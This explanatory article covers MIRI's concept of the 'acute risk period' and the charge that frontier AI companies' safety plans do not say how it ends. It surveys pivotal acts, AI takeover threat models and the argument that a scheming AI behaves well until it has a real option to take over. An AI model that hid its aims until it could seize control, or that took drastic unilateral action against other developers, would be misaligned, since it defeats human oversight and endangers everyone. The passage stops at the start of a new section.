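# The charge that frontier AI companies' safety plans do not say how the acute risk period ends

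## What the acute risk period is

In AI safety, the acute risk period is the time during which some actor could destroy the world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon after learning to build it. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, use the term in a long-running complaint that the leading AI companies plan how to build AGI carefully but do not explain what ends the danger once somebody has built it.

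Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI would not have human values by default, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including where they cannot check it. MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of that problem for years, grew pessimistic around 2020, and now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved it. Its president, Nate Soares, puts the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. That is high even among people who are worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of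 the most cited scientists in the field, has said about 10%.

MIRI directs its complaint most often at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in its 2018 Charter that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter reflects the company's founding aims more than its present ones, since heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) covers a newer set of principles in which chief executive Sam Altman puts less weight on a future AGI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as a public benefit corporation (a business with a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders), and says it hopes to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety.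 Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, was formed by merging two older laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. It too presents AGI as something to expect, and says AGI could cause one of the greatest transformations in history.

### Where the line between danger and safety falls

The acute risk period ends when nobody can destroy the world with AGI any more. In the stable period that follows, people can make choices about the long run without haste. This period resembles the "long reflection" that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed.

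The line between the acute risk period and the stable period depends on what actors in the world are able to do, not on whether researchers have solved alignment. If somebody published a complete and correct method for aligning AGI tomorrow, the acute risk period would continue, because a developer who ignored the method, misapplied it or wanted to do harm could still cause the catastrophe. The stable period can also start while much of alignment remains unsolved, and MIRI expects people to do a good part of that work then.

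Calling the period "acute" depends on beliefs about AI that not everybody shares. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not pause at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human. MIRI therefore expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, MIRI expects human extinction.

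The Go example is weaker than it looks, because a program can play millions of games against itself but cannot run millions of biology experiments that way. If MIRI is wrong about the speed, others might have time to notice and contain a dangerous system, and the period would be much less acute.

MIRI's researchers use the term "pivotal act" for an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects and could move the world from danger into stability. Here it usually means using AGI to prevent others from building a catastrophic system. They deliberately keep the term narrow. A result that makes alignment slightly easier, as one contribution among hundreds, is welcome but isn't pivotal, because it leaves the world in roughly as much danger as before.

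### MIRI's chain of reasoning from 2017

MIRI set out how these ideas fit together in a fundraising post. In December 2017 MIRI (2017) wanted money to hire about ten research staff, and under the heading "Strategic background" it told donors what the work was ultimately for. The method was to reason backwards. Name the outcome you want, ask what the likeliest way of getting there is, then ask the same about that, and go on until you reach something people can do today. MIRI arrived at eight links:

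1. Humanity works out the best long-run future it can, taking all sentient beings into account, and brings it about. MIRI added that people can say very little with confidence yet about what that future looks like.
2. To do so, humanity needs a stable period in which decision-makers can improve their judgement and researchers can, among other things, solve alignment for fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before a stable period can begin, the acute risk period has to end.
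4. To end it, somebody has to use a technology that reduces the risk. MIRI thought that several future technologies might serve, and named none.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have AGI develop it. MIRI had task-directed AGI in mind, a system that does a limited job people have set it, and expected a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks to be sufficient.
6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI", which is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. Each further capability makes alignment harder.
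7. Success at this would probably have two causes. One (7a) is a lead: a trustworthy project reaches AGI far enough ahead of everyone else to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. The other (7b) is that its developers understand how their system works on the inside, well enough to account for what all of its AGI-grade computation is doing.
8. That understanding depends on leading researchers steering, from early on, towards designs that are comparatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect most other designs to be fixable afterwards without delays of several years.

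Ending the acute risk period comes before any choice about the long run because of time pressure. While some developer might cause a catastrophe at any moment, people have to respond fast, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under that kind of pressure to go catastrophically wrong. In ordinary politics, a later government can usually undo a hasty decision, but AGI may take that remedy away. According to *AGI and Lock In*, AGI would make it possible to preserve entire minds, rather than the thin record of knowledge and wishes that earlier societies could preserve in writing, and institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values with extreme stability. A group that hurried to install its own idea of the good future might then make its errors permanent. Nobody has a settled idea of that future, either. As late as December 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*,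 welcomed that people had finally begun to discuss what they would do with an aligned superintelligence.

MIRI wanted the project in link 7a to have tight operational security, research that stays inside the organisation, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset and sufficient resources, and to make alignment work its top priority. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained the vaguer conditions in the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. He said trustworthy command meant that everyone in the chain of command understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training cannot interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. Commitment to the common good included moral humility, which he described as not rushing to carry out every idea that sounds good. In 2017, MIRI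 did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions.

The understanding in link 7b was also a demanding condition, and the field does not seem to be getting closer to meeting it. OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitoring a model is much less demanding than accounting for all the important computation inside it.

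Bensinger wrote his clarifications to correct misreadings of the chain. Some readers had taken "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible before deploying. MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also keep its capabilities to the minimum. Limiting capabilities did not justify careless safety work, since a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out far smarter than its builders intended. One reader then asked whether developers could deal with a known flaw that would show up only at large scale by running the system at small scale. Bensinger thought a team that had to rely heavily on this with its first AGI would probably be in serious trouble. He preferred a system that never searches for solutions its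 developers don't want over one that searches for them and fails for lack of hardware.

MIRI had no project to build an AGI and end the acute risk period itself, though other readers took the eight links for its own work plan. Its research went into link 8 and aimed to help whoever did build AGI choose better designs. Bensinger described the list as what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". Someone can therefore believe that a good outcome would most likely come about this way and still think a good outcome unlikely. MIRI called the chain its "mainline" scenario and noted that other paths were less probable but still deserved some of the world's effort.

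Some links are also firmer than others. Anyone who accepts that AGI could soon destroy the world, and that rushed permanent decisions are dangerous, has more or less accepted the first three. Links 4 to 6 are uncertain predictions about technology, so a person can agree that the acute risk period has to end but doubt that ending it requires an AGI.

### Why one aligned system is not enough

Suppose a company builds a perfectly aligned AGI, and six months later a less careful developer, working from similar ideas, builds an unaligned one. The first company's success does not prevent this. Whether the acute risk period has ended depends on everyone who is able to build an AGI, not just on the first company. To end the period, the company would have to use its AGI to change what the other developer can do, or somebody else would have to change it.

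In a hypothetical case where each developer who builds AGI has a 95% chance of aligning it, independently of the others, the chance that ten developers all succeed is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. For twenty developers it is about 36%. If better alignment research raised each developer's chance to 99%, the chance that all twenty succeed would be about 82%, but it would still fall with each new developer. The calculation also assumes that a single failure is fatal and that the aligned AGIs already running protect nobody from the next misaligned one. People who expect defences to work reject this second assumption, which explains a good part of their disagreement with MIRI.

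OpenAI has acknowledged part of the problem. In its November 2026 post, the company warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That risk does not depend on a rival developer. OpenAI also made a point much closer to MIRI's. It wrote that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September despite the competitive disadvantage. Other developers remain free to continue when one company pauses.

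Some proposals for ending the acute risk period rely on a decisive act, in which a single project uses its AGI to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic system. Links 4 to 7 of MIRI's chain lead up to this kind of ending. Others rely on defences that spread through society until a dangerous system can no longer do irreparable harm. OpenAI gives a version of this idea in *Built for broad benefit*, where it says it believes the future is safer if power is widely distributed and more of the world can help to build a "resilience ecosystem".

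The remaining kind is political control, where states restrict who may build such systems or temporarily ban them. MIRI now works towards this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out terms for halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue without catastrophic risk. Such a halt does not require anyone to build an AGI first, so MIRI still has the goal in link 3 but is looking for a different way to reach it. By the definition of the acute risk period, though, an agreement would end the period only if nobody could break it and build the system anyway.

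## The charge that company plans stop before the danger is over

MIRI's researchers have made their complaint in blog posts, comment threads and notes on a chief executive's draft, but apparently never as a single argument. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Several developers can build AGI or will soon be able to, and there will be more of them unless something prevents it.
2. A misaligned AGI from any one of them could do irreversible harm to everyone.
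3. When one developer aligns its own system, the others can still build whatever they could have built before.
4. So the danger lasts until somebody stops the other developers, or until the world can withstand what they build.
5. A company that works towards AGI adds to this danger. It therefore owes the public an account of how the danger ends and what its own system would do to end it.
6. The leading companies have not published such an account, or have published one that would fail.
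7. Their plans therefore don't justify what they are doing, even if they build very carefully.

Steps 1 to 4 restate the reasoning behind the acute risk period. Someone who expects AI to advance slowly, or defences to keep up, can reject the argument at step 2 or soon after. Step 5 is a moral claim, and most of the replies dispute it. Step 6 is about documents and should be easy to check, but critics have meant three different things by it.

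Critics who make this charge can mean three things. The first is that a company has no plan at all, which the company can refute by publishing one. The second is that a company has a plan for aligning its AI but hasn't explained what the aligned AI is for, especially what it would do about a developer six months behind. The third is that a company has explained how the danger ends, but its approach would not stop the next developer. No document can settle this third dispute, because it depends on how fast AI improves and how well defences work. MIRI has made all three complaints, at different times and against different companies.

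### The challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind

In December 2022 Rob Bensinger published a challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI had recently described its approach to alignment research in a blog post. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the approach was wrong (Bensinger summarised it as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI), but they strongly supported the decision to publish it. They asked Anthropic and DeepMind to settle on a plan too, write it down and announce it. The plan could branch where the company was unsure, and could leave sensitive parts vague.

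Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a secret plan, good or bad. Soares guessed that individuals at both companies probably had plans or pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on one.

None of the critics expected events to go according to plan. They wanted written plans because writing one forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and work out what must change if an assumption fails. Outsiders can also argue about a published plan, and companies might start to compete over whose is the most sensible. Bensinger accepted two reasons for holding back detail. People may react badly to a good idea that sounds weird if a short public document explains it poorly, and some details could help others build more capable AI. He asked only for something more concrete than building AGI and trusting the staff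 to be conscientious once it arrived.

One reader called OpenAI's document a meta-plan and asked the company to list its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a mechanism that would force a change of course if the assumptions failed.

The challenge is about alignment and does not cover what an aligned AGI would be for. OpenAI was praised for a document on the same subject, getting AI to do what people intend. Bensinger went further in a comment under the challenge, after a reader asked about MIRI's own plan. He would recommend that groups advancing AI capabilities aim for a pivotal act, choosing the one that is easiest to align among those that would end the acute risk period. He also thought that any organisation trying to build AGI needed a plan for deploying it as well as for aligning it.

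Another reader objected that thinking humanity needs a pivotal act is very different from recommending one to these particular groups. Such an act takes a great deal of good judgement, and in this reader's opinion capabilities researchers had shown bad judgement by choosing that work. The objection is a problem for MIRI because, if the companies are as reckless as MIRI believes, asking them to complete their plans with a decisive act means asking untrustworthy people to do something enormously consequential. The recommendation makes sense only as a second best, for people who will build AGI whatever MIRI tells them.

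The challenge was also weakened as evidence because MIRI had not shown a draft to Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, and Bensinger admitted that the information might be mistaken or out of date. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader asked what MIRI had to lose by checking. Another thought that well-regarded people who are paid for this work should meet a higher standard than the typical poster, and that contacting the companies would have taken little time. Bensinger answered that a norm of clearing criticism with its targets would discourage many people from criticising at all. He preferred to argue in public, and promised to display any correction from the companies prominently.

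That is a decent defence of publishing rough opinions, but the disputed claim was a factual one about two organisations, and an email might have cleared it up. One commenter expected that both companies had done plenty of strategic thinking but had no agreed document, which is close to what Soares had guessed. The challenge is therefore good evidence that MIRI knew of no published plan from either company at the end of 2022, but weak evidence about what the companies' staff had worked out in private.

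### Soares's notes on Altman's draft

The argument with OpenAI soon moved beyond whether the company had a plan. In early 2023 Sam Altman sent Soares a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond", a blog post about OpenAI's strategy, and Soares commented on it line by line. After Altman published the final version, Soares posted his comments online alongside it, adding blunter ones because he worried that his politeness had made their disagreements look minor.

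Altman and Soares disagreed most sharply about access. Altman had written that OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be widely and fairly shared. Soares was happy with sharing the benefits, but he guessed that early AGIs would be able to gain a decisive advantage over the entire rest of the world, so equal access for everyone sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought it critical that everyone have similar access once the world had left the acute risk period. Altman's sentence did not distinguish between access during that period and access after it, and he published it unchanged.

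Soares had similar doubts about shared governance, and thought design by committee was a bad way to avert the destruction of the world. If someone was building superweapons and governments weren't responding, he would accept other people building defensive technology behind closed doors to buy time, though he would much rather governments did it. He added that people who believe their powerful technology isn't endangering the world are often wrong.

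The other large disagreement was over continuous deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a series of less powerful systems so that the company and society can learn from each. Altman wrote in his draft that the purpose was to avoid a situation in which humanity has only one shot to get AGI right. Soares did not think the practice would help with the one-shot problems he expected, and suspected it was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities. In the final version, Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize".

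Soares gave little argument for his view in the notes, and in one place wrote that he wasn't trying to argue the point there. MIRI gave its reasoning later, in *The Problem*. The paper argues that an AI with no real option to take over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has that option, and that even a fairly unintelligent schemer can work out that it should behave well until the option appears. If that is right, a developer can learn little about the first strong system from a hundred well-behaved weak ones. People can still learn a good deal about misuse from the weak systems, and lawmakers have time to react. Altman was counting on those benefits too, and MIRI's argument doesn't undermine them.

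Altman also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this reassuring and took it to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop. Soares found it too vague to understand and asked for a clearer statement. Altman's only change was to narrow the promise to plans "around continuous deployment". OpenAI's later pause in training shows that it was willing to change course, but Altman didn't explain in his post what would trigger or end such a pause.

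Some of the edits addressed Soares's objections. He had complained that capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and the published text adds a sentence about the importance of increasing the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Altman also deleted a closing sentence about OpenAI's approach to alignment research. Soares had said that approach basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very aligned. Overall, Soares had the impression that Altman had accommodated other people's views without changing his own.

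OpenAI did have an account of how the danger would be handled. Altman's plan was to release systems gradually, let institutions adapt, bring in regulation, and have the AGI projects coordinate to slow down at critical moments. Soares thought it would fail. He remarked that the only plan he had heard for slowing down was to keep deploying and hope to learn something.

### How MIRI hardened the charge in 2025 and 2026

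By 2025 the companies had published far more. Several had adopted safety frameworks, which are policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. In April 2025 Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote in a MIRI series but not on the institute's behalf.

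Collman and colleagues' main objection is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against each, but never estimate the total risk. They wanted a process that quantifies the chance that a company fails to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance that it fails to detect one, the chance that it cannot provide adequate safeguards, and the risk that remains after all the safeguards. They found no such process in any of the five frameworks. They compared managing these risks to crossing a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the mines you can't detect. Most companies attempted the first, some had started on the second, and the third was largely absent.

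They expected companies to object that people would attack any number a company published, and answered that this is partly the purpose of publishing one. NASA publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds at which it would halt. When understanding is poor, an honest estimate has wide uncertainty.

Most of this criticism would apply equally in a world with a single AI developer. Anthropic could calculate all four numbers for its own models and act on them faultlessly without constraining any other developer. Collman and colleagues ask for more only towards the end, where they write that errors of this kind must not happen "globally and indefinitely", which no company can achieve by managing its own models well. They also noticed one omission closer to the charge. Anthropic had removed an earlier commitment to arrange its plans and finances so that it could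 pause scaling up its models. None of the other four frameworks had contained such a commitment. Preparing for a pause is part of any serious plan, but a pause by Anthropic would not stop other developers.

MIRI made that last point itself when it republished *The Problem* in August 2025, and also accused the companies of being lax about strategic planning in general. But its position had changed a lot since 2022, when Bensinger could still tell the companies what sort of plan to aim for. MIRI now expected superintelligence to cause extinction no matter who built it, and argued that even a well-funded crash programme would probably fail to recognise a working solution.

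On those premises, every company plan that ends in building superintelligence fails, and only a worldwide halt would be enough. This makes the charge broader but easier to reject, because it now assumes that practically every developer will get alignment wrong, not just that some later developer might. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Someone who puts it at 10% can reject the 2025 argument and still have no answer to the older one about later developers.

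The dispute continued in 2026 over "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bensinger complained that it opened with straw-man versions of Yudkowsky and Soares's views, and that Amodei then dismissed the possibility of the United States and China coordinating to avoid building superintelligence. Bensinger also endorsed a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. According to Greenblatt, Amodei strongly implied that the risk would be reasonable if Anthropic were the leading company and had a small buffer to use for building more carefully. Greenblatt didn't believe that Anthropic had the problem under control. Even if it did, this kind of buffer is a lead over other companies, so it lasts only until the next one catches up.

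Bensinger, however, writes mostly about candour. He asks whether an uninformed person could learn from Anthropic's typical public statement how dangerous its own leaders think the situation is, and he thinks they plainly couldn't. He mentions what "passes for" Anthropic's plan for aligning and deploying superintelligence only to set it aside. His text is therefore good evidence of how little MIRI's staff trust Anthropic, but almost no evidence of whether Anthropic has explained how the danger ends.

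The straw-man accusation is disputed. Amodei had written that the pessimists assume an AI fixated on one narrow goal, and Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals makes no difference. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that Amodei's description was fair because a superintelligence with a hundred simple goals would still behave as if it had one. In the commenter's view, Amodei's mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when the pessimists had argued for it at length.

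In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as ending by affirming Anthropic's commitment to the race on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. MIRI agrees that others will go ahead, but concludes that this is why careful building isn't enough. Amodei also doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since companies train them in similar ways and they could all fail together. He therefore needs another safeguard, and he looks partly to governments for it.

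### Does a company owe such an account?

Step 5 of the argument is less obvious than MIRI tends to assume. A firm that runs a nuclear plant has to show that its own plant is safe, but nobody asks it to explain how every other operator in the world will avoid a meltdown. It is not clear why an AI company should have to answer for its rivals.

Two differences weaken the comparison. A meltdown elsewhere would not destroy the careful firm's plant and all its customers, whereas a misaligned superintelligence built by any developer could kill everyone. And the careful AI company may well be helping the careless one by showing what is possible and speeding up the race. If a company argues that it should build AGI because otherwise somebody worse will, the other developers are part of its case, so it can't call them somebody else's business when people ask what happens after it wins.

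Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, replied to the December 2022 challenge in the comments. He welcomed the criticism and linked to a longer defence of using AI to do alignment research, though he didn't expect it to persuade most people there. On this view, people don't have to work out how to align a superintelligence if they can align the next generation of models and have those models help with the generation after. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that checking alignment research is easier than producing it, and that he thought the approach was pretty likely to work. In July 2023, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he gave a target of solving the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

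Even the critical essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* called this probably the closest thing to an actual, plausible plan that anyone had. But AI research assistants speed up all AI research, including the dangerous kind. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that Leike's view is consistent only if the "alignment tax" is very small, meaning that an aligned system takes hardly more resources to build than an unaligned one, or if OpenAI will have a large lead and the discipline not to build AGI until it has a working alignment method.

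Of those two conditions, only the small alignment tax would affect what the next developer does. If the tax were close to zero and the method public, even a careless competitor would probably use it, though a malicious one still would not. A large lead gives OpenAI time to align its own system, but other developers still build theirs afterwards. Leike seems to have known that his answer was partial, since 80,000 Hours lists among the interview's topics the many other actors who would have to do their jobs really well. The head of an alignment team can reasonably leave the rest to others, but OpenAI as a whole cannot, because it decides what the aligned system does.

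Later events don't support the plan much either. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team ten months after announcing it, as MIRI points out, and Leike claimed that the company had severely under-resourced it. He now works at Anthropic, and he told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. He hasn't given up on automating alignment research. According to a second-hand summary in Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike*, he expects that automated researchers could put thousands of researcher-years into alignment within a few months. If so, a rival with a similar model could put as much work into capabilities in the same time.

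One reply to the charge is that nobody can plan that far ahead. MIRI's own history gives this some support. A company that had adopted the 2017 chain as its official plan would have had to abandon it in 2025, when MIRI wanted a worldwide halt instead.

But because MIRI wrote the chain down, anyone can see which links it gave up and ask why. Bensinger argued in 2022 that written plans are useful for this reason, and he explicitly allowed for branches. Amodei doesn't rely on this excuse anyway. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he grants that nobody can predict the future with complete confidence but concludes that "we have to do the best we can to plan anyway".

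The reply also confuses how the acute risk period will end with how a company would recognise that it had ended. A company could describe the second without knowing the first. It could also commit in advance to what it would do in a few scenarios. Suppose its models can do most AI research unaided, its nearest rival is three months behind, and no government has acted. The company could say now whether it would continue, stop, hand the system to a state, or publish its safety methods, and it wouldn't need to predict the long-term future to do so. The absence of a published answer doesn't prove that no company has one, since a company that meant to use its AGI against rival projects would have good reasons not to announce it.

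**It is a task for governments.** This is the strongest reply. A private company has no authority to stop other people from building things, and it would alarm most of the public if it tried. Amodei firmly believes that some government action will be necessary, because only governments can bind everyone. Many AI company employees seem to agree. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,300 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI progress.

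MIRI agrees as well. Since it now thinks that only a worldwide halt can work, it can hardly fault a company for being unable to end the danger alone. But it can ask how the company behaves while governments do nothing. A company that leaves the job to governments should tell them so loudly, and shouldn't argue against the measures that would do it. The critics think Anthropic falls short on both counts. Amodei wants interventions to be as "surgical" as possible, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic used such arguments against SB 1047, a proposed California AI law that he considered remarkably surgical already. Bensinger cites testimony to lawmakers in which Amodei called long-term risks abstract and distant, and suggested approaching them indirectly through more imminent ones. A company may honestly believe that a particular law is bad, but if its plan depends on governments acting, it needs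 some view of which action would be enough and what it will do if governments never take it.

MIRI also had no organisational plan for solving alignment, as Bensinger admitted when a reader asked in December 2022. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares were sharing their models of the problem and looking out for promising ideas, and that a few research directions offered a "tiny scrap of hope" but none offered a significant amount.

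This is weak as a charge of hypocrisy, because MIRI wasn't building AGI and a critic of a plan doesn't have to supply a better one. Still, MIRI had a fairly detailed account of what an aligned AGI would be for but no idea how to align one, while OpenAI had a plan for aligning one but had not explained how it would be used to stop the next developer. The pivotal act that Bensinger recommended needed both, so he was asking the companies to aim at something his own colleagues could not explain how to do. He could reply that if nobody can write a complete plan, nobody should be building AGI, which is more or less what MIRI went on to argue. People who think AGI will arrive whatever the careful people do will find that reply unhelpful.

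**The danger may pass without a plan.** Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this objection in an exchange that Bensinger reposted. They were arguing about William MacAskill, whom Bensinger had taken to be fairly content with how the companies were doing. As Shlegeris understands it, MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5%, considers that far too high, and thinks the companies reckless, but is more optimistic than MIRI about what happens when people are not very thoughtful or competent. According to Shlegeris, when somebody says that things will probably be fine because of some consideration, MIRI's staff often mistake this for a claim that a plan guarantees success. He said the consideration is often a supposed feature of the world rather than a plan.

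MacAskill has also objected to how MIRI describes the alternatives. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he responded to the accusation that he was putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. He said this describes MIRI's position better than his own. He favours trying many things at once.

The charge has a real gap, because the acute risk period could end, or never properly begin, without any company having planned for it. This could happen if defences improve by themselves or alignment turns out to be easy for everyone. Step 4 of the argument allows for that. But a company that is counting on something like this can write that down, say how confident it is, and name the evidence that would change its mind. Several partial measures may also add up to safety, but somebody has to check whether they do. In Shlegeris's account, even MacAskill,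 the optimist, still gives takeover a one in twenty chance.

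## The case for one decisive act

In September 2021 Yudkowsky explained to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, why he thought somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act. Even in a best case, where people had solved many of the social problems around AI, he expected only three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI and could decide not to scale it up to a lethal level. After that, too many others would have AGI code that would destroy the world if somebody turned its intelligence up far enough.

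In a chat with other researchers the same month, he sketched how AGI might spread. DeepMind gets it first. If nobody steals the code immediately, another developer builds AGI about a year later, and if that developer is Anthropic, it may hold back too. Within about two years, AGI starts to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal the code from one another. Even if the first three groups to get AGI keep their systems weak, the fourth does not limit its own.

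Restraint by the leaders therefore only delays the catastrophe. While there are still only a few leaders, somebody has to stop everyone else. Yudkowsky thought that if people could do this without AGI, they could do it today, and he knew of no act that would work. The leaders would therefore have to use their AGI. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised this step in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) by saying that either the world is destroyed or somebody uses AGI for a pivotal act before a careless actor destroys it.

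Yudkowsky did not derive the three months or the two years from anything. In 2022 he wrote that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could, and elsewhere in that text he used six months, one year and three years. A ten-year window would give the leaders far more time to work, but it would still end. The argument depends much less on the exact number than on the claim that a single late and careless developer is enough to kill everyone, whatever the earlier developers have built by then.

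### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is "guarded", meaning that people should refuse to stretch it. The term also covered catastrophes until November 2021, when Bensinger changed the entry, with Yudkowsky's agreement, because researchers needed a word for the good events alone.

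The definition guards against the temptation to justify easier research by a weak link to catastrophe. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety. A researcher may prefer to write about robotic trucks causing unemployment, because that paper is sure to get finished. To connect it to the end of the world, the researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Every step is possible, but trucking jobs are one influence among hundreds on relations between countries. If arguments like this count, almost any research counts, and money meant for the hardest problems goes to work that universities would have done anyway.

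Arbital illustrates the idea with a deck of cards. Superintelligences are the aces, red for good and black for catastrophic, and all other AI systems are ordinary cards. Researchers keep dealing until an ace turns up. An excellent voice assistant is an ordinary card and isn't pivotal. Neither is a card that slows the dealing by 1%, or one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though the second would be highly desirable. A card that changes the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even before anyone draws an ace.

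By this standard, curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. Making some people much smarter than anyone alive today might be pivotal. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

It is less clear how much delay is enough. In one discussion of the term, a participant suggested a nuclear strike on every chip factory on Earth as an example. The answer was that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would run AGI on old chips, and the world would be back where it started. The participant replied that if AI is otherwise going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years means five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. That is a fair point, since whether a delay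 is pivotal depends on what people can do with it, and nobody knows how long alignment takes.

### Choosing the act that needs the least dangerous thinking

If several acts would be enough, the developers have to choose one. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, which Yudkowsky last edited in October 2017, argues that because every increase in an AI's power makes it a little more dangerous, the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. This is the plan that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may not be the one that looks safest from outside.

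An AI that searches every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal is more dangerous than one that searches a single field. Designers might therefore keep the AI's routine work within one field. It would need permission for each wider search, and people would check the results before it continued.

In Arbital's main example, developers have an AI that can build molecular machines, and they keep it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on computers at high speed, with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. In one day, each researcher has about 27 years to think. In three months, the short end of Yudkowsky's window, each has 2,500 years, and the fifty together have 125,000.

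The researchers still have to solve alignment and may fail, but they no longer have to rush, and they can check their work as often as they like. The example fits the minimality rule because people do the thinking about values and AI design, and the AI does only engineering, even though that engineering looks alarming.

Ngo had suggested an alternative that sounds much gentler, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. He distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world, and expected the first to be safer. Yudkowsky thought the reverse, because to solve alignment an AI has to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He considered both more dangerous than designing molecular machines. He also said that any output people read or use has effects in the world, whatever the AI's makers call the task.

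He also doubted that developers could train one ability without training closely related ones. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the skills are nearly the same. Ngo thought there was a large gap between an AI that understands science very well and one that has the goal of taking over. He pointed to GPT-3, an early language model, as some evidence that reasoning and agency can exist separately. The two men did not settle this. Someone who sides with Ngo can accept the minimality rule and still choose alignment research as the least dangerous task.

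One weakness of the uploading example is that the AI has to copy brains accurately without modelling minds in detail, even though it needs some way to tell whether a copy works. Arbital assumes that the AI finds a way to do so without running whole brains as tests. The technology for uploading the fifty researchers is also close to the technology in one of the possible existential catastrophes listed in the same entry, in which a brain scan is so detailed that people work out the brain's algorithms and quickly build an unaligned AI from them.

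### Why melting GPUs was a stand-in

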